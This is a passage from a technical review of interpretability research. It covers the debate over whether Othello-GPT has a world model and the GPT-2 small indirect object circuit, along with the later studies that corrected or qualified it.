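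The 9 of 180 result holds for single features of the SAEs the team first trained, but not for groups of features, which recover most of the board in the synthetic model.

The evidence for the bag of heuristics is stronger for move prediction than for the computation of the board. Singh's experiments support the claim that many individual neurons follow local rules when the model predicts moves. Maar's failed test is too uncertain to refute the same claim about how the model computes the board, but nobody has yet rebuilt the board from a list of such rules.

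## Othello-GPT, 2024 to 2026: whether a decodable board is a world model

Many people have taken the Othello results as evidence that language models build "world models". The AI researcher Andrew Ng, for example, argued in 2023 that such models understand the world to some extent, a claim that *Map Users and Mapmakers* (Wu, 2026) examines. By the end of 2023, researchers could read the board from the synthetic model's activations and change the model's moves by editing the board encoded in them, but they had no agreed way to decide whether this amounts to a world model. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025), discussing this research, points out that different tests can lead to different conclusions.

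### A definition to test

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, proposed a definition that experiments can check. All three had worked on the 2022 Othello study. Under their definition, a network contains a world model if a simple function of its activations gives the same answer as a simple description of the world. For Othello, the world is a game in progress, the description is the board, and the simple function can be a linear probe. As an equation, this is

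g(f(α(w))) = φ(w).

Here w is the game, α(w) is the list of moves the network receives, f computes the activations at some layer, g is the probe, and φ(w) is the actual board.

Many trivial cases would satisfy this equation, so they added three conditions:

- A world model is learned if no equally simple function can get it directly from the input.
- It is emergent if no equally simple function can get it from the network's output.
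- It is causal if it determines some aspect of the output, so that editing it has predictable effects.

The definition does not depend on how well the network performs. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe by looking up the moves in a table, but it would be unhelpful to call that a model of the game. The network only has to represent the current state of the world, not simulate what happens next, and the equation can hold approximately. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think that many networks combine a world model with heuristics, and they give Othello-GPT as an example. The evidence that Othello-GPT uses a bag of heuristics therefore does not count against its having a world model in this sense.

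The synthetic model probably satisfies the emergent condition, because it outputs scores for possible moves and does not directly output the owner of each disc. The other two conditions need more careful tests.

### How much of the board the moves give away

The untrained network in the 2022 study was an indirect check on whether the board was learned. Garg measured directly how much of the board a classifier can get from the list of moves without working out any flips. This is the floor. The ceiling is the best possible score, which for Othello is exactly 100 percent, because the moves determine the board. A probe's score then becomes a share of the gap between them:

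share = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

If the baseline accuracy is 80 percent, a probe with 90 percent accuracy is halfway between the baseline and perfect accuracy, and a probe with 75 percent accuracy gives no evidence that the network has computed anything.

Garg measured the floor in three steps. A classifier given only the move number and the square's position got 62 percent of squares right. Adding information about the last four moves raised this to 66 percent. Adding whether anyone had played on the square, which player had done so and how long ago raised it to about 80 percent. This information describes the board as it would look if discs never changed colour. Most of the errors must come from filled squares, where the accuracy was only about 65 percent.

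Garg then trained probes on the original synthetic model, using 1,000 new games of random legal moves:

| Labels | Floor | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Share of gap, linear | Share of gap, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | 80% | 74% | 89% | −30% | 45% |
| Mine, yours, empty | 81% | 99% | 98% | 92% | 92% |

The linear probe did worse than a classifier that ignored flips when it used the old labels, but it recovered nearly all of the gap with the new ones. When Garg added the activations to the move summary as input to linear classifiers, accuracy rose by 18 percentage points for "mine" and "yours" and did not improve for black and white. The synthetic model has therefore computed the effect of flips and stored it in a form that a linear probe can read, as the learned condition requires.

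The 45 percent for the nonlinear probe is probably too low. Garg trained it on only about 4,700 positions per square and describes the results as lower bounds. The best two-layer probes in the 2022 study were right about 98.3 percent of the time, which would close a little over 90 percent of the gap if the same floor applied to their test games. The floor could also be higher, because a classifier that guessed some flips with rough local rules would beat one that ignored them. A higher floor would reduce every probe's share of the gap.

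Changing the rules of Othello can eliminate the gap in probe accuracy between trained and untrained networks. In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) trained networks of about the same size as Othello-GPT on several variants of the game. In one variant, players place discs under the normal rules but discs never flip. Every game then fills in the same checkerboard in a different order, so a disc's colour depends only on its square. A linear probe reads this board perfectly even from an untrained network, so training contributes nothing to its decodability.

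### Boards that probes can read but not edit

Brodjian and colleagues used their variants mainly to test the causal condition. They took 1,000 games, changed the owner of one disc after 20 moves, and checked whether the network's predictions changed to match the new board. A score of −1 means the predictions still match the old board, and +1 means they match the new one. The score counts only squares where the change makes a move legal or illegal.

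They tried three ways of editing the activations. The first adjusts them once, along the directions of a linear probe. The second makes many small adjustments guided by a two-layer probe, as in the 2022 study. The third overwrites one layer with the output of a separate network trained to produce activations from a board. In the table, probe skill is the fraction by which a linear probe reduces errors compared with always guessing each square's most common state.

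| Rules | Probe skill | Linear edit | Two-layer edit | Overwriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Place next to own disc, with flips | 0.947 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| Place next to own disc, no flips | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, no flips | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |

Probes can read the board in all four networks, but the standard-rules network is the only one where all three kinds of edit work. The two variants that are easiest to read are also the hardest to edit. This makes sense in the checkerboard variant, because the network never needs to represent a disc's colour separately from its square.

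The third row is harder to explain. Legal moves in that variant depend on the discs' colours, so the network must use some information about them, yet the edits fail. When Brodjian and colleagues trained the overwriting network on positions from a single point in the game, instead of all points together, its score rose from −0.03 to +0.86. An edit can therefore fail because the editing method is wrong, even if the network uses the board.

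The result in the first row comes from a new network, but it agrees with the results of editing the original synthetic model in 2022 and 2023, which satisfy the causal condition. A single edit after the fourth or fifth layer was enough in the new network, whereas Li and colleagues had to repeat theirs in every later layer.

### Different routes to the same board

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested for a world model without looking at activations. The Othello openings F5 D6 C3 D3 C4 and F5 D6 C4 D3 C3 produce the same board with the same player to move, so the same continuations are legal after both. A network that tracks the board should therefore accept the same continuations after both openings, and the paper's compression test checks whether it does.

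Their distinction test uses openings that lead to different boards. For any two such boards, some sequence of moves is legal on one and illegal on the other. The test measures how many of these sequences the network correctly accepts after one opening and rejects after the other. It also measures how many of the differences in the network's predictions correspond to real differences between the boards.

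The sequences need to be long enough, because checking a single move can be very misleading. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players continue until the grid is full. A program that always gives every column the same probability uses no information about the grid, but it predicts a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions because columns are so rarely full.

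They applied the tests to both of the 2022 networks. The synthetic model did well on both, but the championship model did poorly and failed to group most pairs of openings that led to the same board. They also replaced some of each network's moves with other legal moves and let it continue. The synthetic model still played nearly perfect games, however often they did this, while the championship model failed immediately.

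The championship and synthetic models have different weights, so the championship model's failure does not refute findings about the synthetic one. In 2022 the championship model already made far more illegal top predictions than the synthetic one, and Li and colleagues described "dramatic differences" between the two networks' representations, although Vafa and colleagues write that older tests made the networks look similar. But the older figures did not show how fragile the championship model was.

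The compression test is also a less fair measure of the championship model. In random games, the board and the player to move determine the probability of every next move. In human games, the order of earlier moves may carry information about the players, so a network could reasonably make different predictions for the same board. The tests also count a move as accepted only if the network gives it more than a minimum probability, and a network trained on expert games may give a legal but terrible move almost no probability. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) proposes a method that avoids such a threshold. The results with replaced moves are better evidence, because neither problem explains why a network would play illegal moves.

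The synthetic model may have done better because its games were random or because it had far more of them. Another experiment by Vafa and colleagues suggests that the kind of data matters. They trained networks on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan:

| Training routes | Number of routes | Compression score | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 2.9 million | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with varied street lengths | 31 million | 0.05 | 0.24 |
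| Random | 91 million | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A perfect score is 1. Scores changed little between the first two rows, despite ten times as many routes and a much larger network. Random routes made a large difference, although there were also three times as many of them as in the second row. All three networks predicted a legal next turn nearly every time, and linear probes could read the current intersection with at least 91 percent accuracy, so a network can do well on both tests and still have a poor map.

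### Illegal moves over a whole game

The synthetic model's top prediction is almost always legal, but the model has many more chances to make a mistake over a whole game. Cao and colleagues generated 1,000 games by choosing each move at random according to the model's probabilities. The model played at least one illegal move in 11.5 percent of these games.

They also calculated the probability of an illegal move from the network's predictions, and report that it rises to 7.1 percent by move 58. In the main text they present this as the probability at a single move, but in the appendix they define it as the cumulative probability over a game. Spread evenly over 57 moves, that would be about 0.13 percent per move. The calculation covers only games that are still legal and leaves out turns when a player has to pass, which may be why the result is lower than the 11.5 percent.

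Cao and colleagues tested whether they could detect illegal moves from the activations by taking legal games and replacing one move in each with an illegal one. The illegal move was on an occupied square, on an empty square where it trapped no discs, or on a square that was legal only for the other player. A linear probe distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89 percent accuracy. Another probe that also had to identify the kind of violation was 78 percent accurate.

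The second probe was worst at recognising moves on occupied squares, even though board probes distinguish empty squares from occupied ones almost perfectly. This may be because Cao and colleagues read the activations after the move, when the square would be occupied whether or not it had been empty before.

The detector based on activation shifts needs no labelled illegal moves, because it only looks for points after which the shifts become unusually small. It still makes many errors, with an AUROC of about 0.68 for ranking illegal moves above legal ones, or 0.75 with a gated SAE. On raw activations, the best cut-off misses about a third of illegal moves and flags about a third of legal ones.

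These results add little to the case for a world model. The network's task is to predict legal moves, so information about legality is close to what it already outputs. Cao and colleagues also did not edit this information, so they do not claim that the network uses it.

### Whether the board is abstract

In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes that a world model should not only be used by the network but also be abstract and easy to use for answering questions. She was unimpressed by the nonlinear probes of 2022 but changed her mind after the linear results, which she and some collaborators tried and failed to disprove. She accepts that the board affects the network's moves. But she argues that if the network computes the board with a bag of heuristics, this representation may be too specific to this version of the game and hard to adapt, for example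 to a 10 by 10 board.

We can't answer this last question by studying the synthetic model with its weights fixed, because it has no tokens for the extra squares, so evidence about abstraction has to come from new networks. Yuan and Søgaard compared how their seven models, which include versions of T5, LLaMA-2 and Mistral, represent moves, and concluded that the models learn the spatial layout of the board, up to a relabelling of the squares. This is good evidence that many architectures can learn the layout. But the layout never changes during a game, so a network could represent it correctly without representing who owns any of the discs.

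Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, tested abstraction by training single networks on two games at once. In one pair, both games followed the normal rules, but the second used a scrambled vocabulary, so the same token stood for different squares in the two games. The probe directions for the two games at first looked unrelated, but rotating one set to fit the other brought their average similarity to 0.98, where 1 means identical directions. Rotating randomly shuffled directions in the same way brought their similarity only up to 0.68.

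They then fitted a single rotation to the activations from all layers. When they applied it to a normal game's activations at any layer except the last, the network predicted the right moves for the scrambled game almost perfectly. The two games therefore share a representation of the board that does not depend on which token stands for which square.

In another pair of games, the second game deleted trapped discs instead of flipping them and also allowed different moves. Chawla and colleagues could edit the network's board in this game almost as well with probes trained on normal Othello as with probes trained on the game itself. These networks represent the board somewhat abstractly, but they were trained on both games, so the results do not show that a network trained on one game could adapt its board to another.

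### Disagreements about facts and definitions

Some disagreements disappear once both sides specify which network they mean:

| Meaning of "world model" | Synthetic model | Championship model |
|---|---|---|
| A simple probe can read the board, and edits to it change the moves | Yes, with "mine" and "yours" | Unclear, and even the two-layer probes of 2022 got roughly one square in ten wrong |
| The network treats the same board as the same state | Mostly | Mostly not |
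| The representation is abstract and easy to adapt | Not shown | Not shown |

The first two rows state facts that researchers can check on the original weights. Later work upholds the claim that the synthetic model has a world model in both senses. The claim does not hold for Othello-GPT in general, because the championship model does not treat the same board consistently. Researchers still don't know whether the synthetic model computes the board with a compact procedure, which is also a factual question.

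Whether the first row justifies the term "world model" depends on how the term is defined. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think it does and Mitchell does not, and more accurate probes cannot settle that disagreement.

Ng's claim about understanding also raises the question of what the network could learn. Wu imagines two systems with the same map of six places and the same method of finding routes. When both receive complete reports about a new set of connections, one draws a new map and the other keeps using the old one. No test on the original map could have revealed this difference, because the two systems answer every question about that map identically. Similarly, the experiments on the synthetic model tested how it uses a board representation it had already learned in training, not whether it could learn one for an unfamiliar game.

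## GPT-2 small, 2022 to 2023: the indirect object circuit and its first corrections

Researchers could check any claim about Othello-GPT against the real board, but language has no such record of what a model should be computing. Wang and colleagues therefore chose a task with an obvious algorithm. To complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model can list the names, discard the one that appears twice and output the other.

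GPT-2 small does this task reliably. On 100,000 such sentences, it scored the right name above the repeated one 99.3 percent of the time, by an average of 3.56 logits (the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities).

### How the circuit finds "Mary"

At each token, an attention head computes a query and compares it with a key from every earlier token. The better the match, the more attention the earlier token gets, and the more of its content (its value) the head copies forward. The proposed circuit consists of seven classes of attention heads. In the table, 10.7 means head 7 of layer 10, counting from zero.

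| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first "John" |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | At "went", record that the token before it was "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", use that record to attend to "went" |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the final "to", steer the name movers' attention away from "John" |
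| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and lower its score |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Mostly copy names after the ablation of the name movers |

These add up to 26 heads, the number in the full paper. Wang and colleagues' abstract on the NeurIPS conference site lists 28, also in seven classes.

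The model detects the repeated name in two ways. Duplicate token heads match the second "John" directly with the first. Induction heads detect the repetition indirectly, by attending to the token that followed the first "John". Both write the result into the residual stream at the second "John", and the S-inhibition heads move it to the final "to". There it changes the queries of the name movers, which then attend mainly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

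The S-inhibition heads could be passing on which name to avoid, or where in the sentence that name first appeared. Wang and colleagues separated these signals by replacing the heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. For example, swapping the names in the first clause gives "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The repeated name is still "John", but its first position has changed. The results roughly fit the formula

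score difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name,

where each signal is +1 if it is unchanged and −1 if it is reversed, and the name signal is 0 for an unrelated name. With the position intact and an unrelated name, the formula predicts 2.31, and the measured difference was 2.45. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name itself, a detail that the simple three-step algorithm does not contain.

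### Tracing the paths

Ordinary activation patching cannot show whether a head affects the output directly or through other heads. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced path patching, which tests one route at a time. To test whether head A affects the output through the query of head B, they:

1. ran the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and saved all the activations;
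2. ran the original sentence again with head A's output from the altered version, holding every other head at its original output, and recorded the query that head B would now compute;
3. ran the original sentence once more, changing only head B's query to the recorded one.

If the lead of "Mary" over "John" shrinks in the last run, the route from A to B matters. The same method can test a head's direct route to the output.

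Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. Only a few late heads had a large direct effect on it. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, the name movers, raised the correct name's lead, and 10.7 and 11.10 lowered it. Four other heads strongly affected the name movers' queries, and Wang and colleagues called these the S-inhibition heads. They then traced what fed into the S-inhibition heads and found the duplicate token and induction heads, and from there the previous token heads.

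Path patching shows that a head matters but not what it does, so the team also tested the proposed roles. They simulated a name mover attending only to one name. In more than 95 percent of cases, that name was among the five tokens whose scores the head raised most, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. They also gave the model random tokens followed by an exact repeat. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the previous token more than any other heads, and the main duplicate token and induction heads also ranked near the top for their roles. These tests contain no sentences about Mary and John, so they are good evidence that the roles are not specific to the task.

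### Three tests of a circuit

Wang and colleagues then tested the circuit as a whole. Let F be the average lead of the right name, M the full model, and C the circuit with all other heads ablated. K is a set of heads from the circuit, v is a single head, and ∖ means "without".

| Test | Quantity | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | \|F(M) − F(C)\| | Small | 0.46, so the circuit recovers 87% of the lead of 3.56 |
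| Completeness | \|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)\| | Small for every K | Small for random sets and whole classes, but up to 3.09 for the worst sets found |
| Minimality | \|F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)\| | Large for some K, for each v | At least 1% of the full model's lead for every head |

The completeness test can reveal a second mechanism that a faithful circuit has left out. When such a mechanism is missing, removing the known heads from both the circuit and the model makes the circuit fail, but the model still works.

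Trying every possible set K of heads would take too long, so the team searched for bad cases by adding one head at a time. The worst set produced a gap almost as large as the model's entire lead, so the circuit failed the strictest version of the test. The sets found this way mixed heads from several classes, and the team could not explain why they caused such large gaps.

Faithfulness alone is not enough to judge a circuit. A simpler circuit, with only 13 heads and no negative or backup name movers, was more faithful than the full circuit: its faithfulness gap was 0.1, compared with 0.46. But it failed the completeness test even for random sets and whole classes of heads, which the full circuit handled successfully.

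The minimality test is lenient, because a change of 1 percent in either direction is enough to pass. The third name mover, head 9.6, passed even though removing it improved the circuit's lead from 1.91 to 2.11 after heads 9.9 and 10.0 had been removed.

All three tests also left the MLP layers intact. Removing any single MLP layer after the first had little effect, but removing all of those later layers at once made the model prefer the wrong name by 1.1 points. The 87 percent therefore describes 26 heads together with every MLP layer. Researchers later found that this percentage depends heavily on how they carry out the ablation, and that the circuit does not reproduce the model's mistakes.

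The circuit did help the team predict a weakness. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating the right name as well should cause errors. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23 percent of the time. This happened 0.4 percent of the time when the added sentence was about John instead, so the extra sentence alone did not explain the errors. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

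### The head that lowers the right answer

The negative name movers were the strangest part of the circuit. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads make the model less confident, which limits the training penalty when it is wrong. But the team had studied the heads mainly on one kind of sentence.

In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied head 10.7 on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. They found that the head counteracts naive copying. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" because it has just appeared. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its score, which makes the correct word, "war", more likely. In the Mary and John sentences, the name movers predict "Mary", which also appeared earlier, so the same mechanism lowers the score of the right answer.

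The team sampled completions from the 5 percent where the head had the largest effect, and 80 percent of these met the team's definition of copy suppression. The weights supported the same account. The researchers simulated the head attending to each token in GPT-2's vocabulary, and for 85 percent of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose scores fell most.

To measure how much of the head's behaviour this explains, they removed everything else it does. They kept its output only from the 5 percent of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and only the part that lowered the score of the token itself. They then compared the model's predictions with the originals using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. The explained share is

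1 − (divergence with the reduced head) / (divergence with the head's direct effect ablated).

For example, if ablating the head's direct effect shifts the predictions by 0.100 and using the reduced head shifts them by 0.023, copy suppression explains 77 percent. The measured figure was 76.9 percent on average, and 88.1 percent for the 1 percent of completions where the ablation had the largest effect.

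This is strong evidence about what the head does when it is active, but weaker evidence about when it is active, because the reduced head still used the model's actual attention values. McDougall and colleagues tried a stricter version that also restricted the queries, and it recovered less of the effect. They say they cannot predict exactly when copy suppression occurs or how strong it will be.

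They also found some support for the original speculation. Removing the direct effect of head 10.7 changed the model from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. But that could be a side effect of suppressing copies, so it is still unknown why such heads form in training.

### What an ablation measures

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the lead of "Mary" fell by only 5 percent. Other heads had changed their behaviour to compensate, an effect researchers now call self-repair. The team classed eight of these heads as backup name movers, using a threshold they admitted was arbitrary. Only four closely resembled the original name movers. One of the others tended to copy the repeated name, which is the wrong answer.

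McDougall and colleagues traced part of the compensation to copy suppression. Once the name movers stop predicting "Mary", the negative heads have less to suppress. If a negative head's contribution to the lead goes from −2 to −1, the lead gains a point without any head replacing the name movers. The two negative heads accounted for 39 percent of the self-repair in this task. Backup heads instead attend less to names when the name movers are copying them, and more when the name movers stop. The researchers could only partly identify the signal that controls this.

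Wang and colleagues suggested that self-repair comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so rewards spare capacity. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a language model with 7 billion weights that was trained without dropout. When they ablated an attention layer in the middle of the model, later layers restored about 70 percent of the lost score. This shows that self-repair can arise without dropout. They say it also disproves the dropout explanation, but dropout could still have contributed to self-repair in GPT-2 small, which was trained differently.

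Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for single heads on ordinary text, in GPT-2 small and several other models. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next token, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair for many heads in later layers, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the model did better after the ablation.

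Some of this compensation comes from rescaling. Before GPT-2 computes its final scores, it divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the division enlarges everything that remains. If the correct token's score is 10 and the divisor shrinks by about 2 percent, the score rises by about 0.2, which offsets about 40 percent of the loss from removing a head that contributed 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimated that rescaling compensates for roughly 30 percent of a head's direct effect, but they warn that the figure is imprecise. Setting a head's output to zero can distort the scale most, so they recommend avoiding this method or holding the divisor fixed.

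An ablation therefore measures a head's contribution together with the rest of the model's response to losing it. Rushing and Nanda think this does limited damage to circuit research, because a few heads usually matter so much more than the rest that they stand out even after partial repair. The risk is greater for borderline heads, which researchers may wrongly include or leave out. Components can also cancel each other without any ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that adjacent layers partly undo each other's work in five of seven model families, though not in GPT-2.

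### An automated search

Finding the circuit by hand took many rounds of patching. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automated this step with an algorithm called ACDC. It treats the model as a network of connections between components and works backwards from the output. At each connection, it substitutes the activation from a sentence with unrelated names. It permanently deletes the connection only if the KL divergence from the full model's predictions rises by less than a chosen threshold.

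In the team's main example, which took eight minutes, ACDC kept nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found. The nine included name movers and S-inhibition heads but neither of the negative heads. With a much lower threshold, ACDC kept 443 of 32,923 connections and recovered the negative heads, but it also kept heads outside the original circuit, such as 9.2 and 11.11. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) credits ACDC with rediscovering "complete circuits" for this task, which overstates a result of nine heads out of 26.

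Conmy and colleagues also scored the algorithm across many thresholds, treating the circuit found by hand as correct. On their scale, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. ACDC scored 0.87 for connections when it used KL divergence, but only 0.59 when it used the right name's lead over the wrong one. It scored 0.54 when it used KL divergence but replaced activations with zeros instead of activations from other sentences. A researcher who had chosen either of the last two settings could have concluded that the algorithm barely worked.

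The hand-found circuit used to score ACDC was also uncertain. The original study had tested individual heads and some of the routes between them, so Conmy and colleagues made a complete list of connections by linking every head in a class to every head in the classes it was supposed to feed. This gave 1,041 connections. They warn that the hand-found circuits probably include unnecessary connections and miss important ones. When ACDC keeps head 9.2, for example, this is scored as a mistake, but Wang and colleagues may have overlooked the head.

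### A larger model and another task

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, looked for the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 Medium, a larger model with different weights. They found all the main kinds of heads, but the negative head behaved differently than in GPT-2 small. It attended only to the second mention of the repeated name and lowered that name's score, which helped the model get the right answer.

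They then used a second task, in which the prompt lists objects on a table, for example a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model must give the colour of the pencil. GPT-2 Medium always named one of the three colours but was right only 49.6 percent of the time. Of the 32 heads in either task's circuit, 25 were in both. The main difference was that the colour task used heads that point to the right object instead of the S-inhibition heads that rule out the wrong person in the name task.

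This suggested that the model might do better if its inhibition heads ruled out the wrong colours. Merullo and colleagues forced three inhibition heads and the negative head to attend to the two wrong colours, and accuracy rose to 93.7 percent. They had to know the wrong answers to make this change, so the gain in accuracy is weaker evidence than the effect on the other heads. The heads that copy colours attended less to the wrong ones, as expected from the name circuit.

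The result supports the idea that models reuse circuits, but it cannot confirm the details of the circuit in GPT-2 small, since it comes from the larger model. Merullo and colleagues had switched models because GPT-2 small did poorly on the colour task.

### The outcome for each part

| Part of the 2022 account | Outcome by early 2024 |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token, induction and previous token heads detect the repeated name | Not independently retested on the same weights |
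| S-inhibition heads steer attention, and name movers copy the other name | Upheld as important, though not all of the individual heads |
| Negative name movers lower the right name | Re-described as copy suppression |
| Backup name movers copy names only after an ablation | Narrowed to the Mary and John sentences |
| Dropout causes the backup behaviour | Refuted as a general explanation, but open for GPT-2 small |
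| The 26 heads are the complete set for the task | Not established, because the circuit failed the strictest completeness test |

The "upheld" in the second row is based mainly on ACDC. This evidence is only partly independent because ACDC also patches in activations from sentences with unrelated names. It can confirm that a head matters, but not that "S-inhibition" correctly describes what the head does.

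The evidence for redescribing the negative heads as copy suppression heads is much stronger for 10.7 than for 11.10. McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression in both, but they measured the 76.9 percent figure only for 10.7. The original observation that these heads lower the correct name's score still holds, but this effect is a special case of a behaviour that usually helps the model.

Rushing and Nanda also saw the backup heads moving names in ordinary text with nothing ablated. When they gave these heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads copied names in the task as well. Name movers and backup heads may therefore be the same kind of head at different depths, with the earlier ones usually acting first.

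## GPT-2 small, 2023 to 2026: whether the interventions showed what they seemed to show

Nearly all the evidence for the indirect object circuit comes from interventions. Researchers changed an activation, saw the lead of "Mary" over "John" change, and inferred what the model does without intervention. Starting in late 2023, several groups tested whether such inferences are justified, mostly on the same GPT-2 small weights.

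### A direction the model does not use

To find out how a model stores one fact, such as which name came first, researchers can patch along a single direction and leave the rest of the activation alone. Let b be the activation on the sentence the model is running, a the activation on another sentence, and v a direction of length 1. The patched activation is

b + (a·v − b·v) v,

where a·v measures how far a extends along v. If the output changes as though the fact had changed, it is natural to conclude that the model stores the fact along v.

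Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this conclusion can be wrong. Suppose a layer has two neurons. Neuron 1 is 1 when Mary comes first and −1 when John does, but later layers ignore it. Neuron 2 is 0 on all these sentences, but later layers would respond if it changed. The two activations are then (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and a researcher can patch the first into the second in four ways:

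| What the patch replaces | Patched activation | What later layers read |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Both neurons | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) | 1 |

The two activations measure 0.71 and −0.71 along the diagonal. The patch therefore adds 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71), or (1, 1), which gives neuron 2 a value that no sentence produces. The output changes, although the model doesn't normally use this layer to handle the order of the names. Makelov and colleagues call neuron 1 causally disconnected, neuron 2 dormant, and the result an interpretability illusion.

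Researchers are likely to run into such directions because they often search for whichever direction has the largest effect. Distributed alignment search (DAS) does this by optimization. Makelov and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 small's layer 8 MLP, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from this MLP. It has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three-quarters of its dimensions are disconnected from its output.

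They looked for a direction that encodes the order of the names, both in this MLP and in the residual stream just after it. They patched between sentences that differed only in that order. The table shows how much of the right name's lead over the wrong one each patch removed. A value above 100 percent means the wrong name is ahead on average.

| What the patch replaces | MLP, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
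|---|---|---|
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the right-hand column, "disconnected" means not read by the three name movers, because every direction in the residual stream is read by at least one later component. The residual-stream direction works with or without its disconnected part. The MLP direction loses most of its effect without that part, and patching the whole MLP even slightly increases the lead. The team also found a more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so such a direction does not depend on anything the layer learned.

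These results are consistent with the circuit. The residual-stream result supports the claim that a signal about position reaches the name movers, and the MLP still looks unimportant. The study does refute the assumption that if patching along a direction works, the model must use that direction.

### The dispute over the word "illusion"

In early 2024, Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom had helped develop DAS, published *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They reproduced the main results but disagreed with Makelov et al. about what the results mean. In their reproduction, patching along one direction changed the model's answer as intended about 70 percent of the time in the residual stream and 4 percent of the time in the MLP.

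One of their objections is that 4 percent means the method found nothing, so the result should mislead nobody. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that the fall in the lead is a better measure, because several components often share a signal and three with an effect this large would together change the answer. The fall in the lead is a reasonable measure of whether a layer contributes at all, but a researcher who had required the answer to change would have avoided the mistake in this case.

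Wu and colleagues also argue that a genuine direction can fail the illusion test. They use a toy network from the original paper, which turns an input x into the hidden activations (x, 0, x) and outputs the third activation plus twice the second. The third neuron carries the signal, but when they remove the disconnected part of its direction and patch along the rest from an input of 5 into an input of 1, the output is 1.8 instead of 5.

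This result depends on the length of what remains, (0, 0.4, 0.2), which is less than 1, but the patching formula requires a length of 1. Rescaling the direction to (0, 0.89, 0.45) gives the hidden activations (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, which is the full effect. A footnote in the reply states that rescaling would make the loss larger, but here it makes the loss smaller. Because the network has only one output, the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider illusory also passes the rescaled test. The example therefore supports neither side, and the evidence has to come from larger networks.

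They object more broadly to the word "illusion", because they regard these directions as facts about the network's geometry that a good method should be able to discover. Makelov and colleagues accept that their results are compatible with an MLP containing two real signals that normally cancel out and that the patch separates. They consider this unlikely, partly because the effect persists when the weights are random.

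Both sides therefore agree about what happens when someone patches the model, but disagree about whether an explanation of the model should include a pathway that ordinary sentences never activate. Christopher Potts, who co-wrote the 2024 reply, is also a co-author of *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025). The paper shows that common interventions often produce activations unlike any natural ones, and argues that this may be harmless for one claim and misleading for another. By that standard, the MLP direction supports the claim that someone can influence the model's answer through layer 8's MLP, but not the claim that the model stores the order of the names there.

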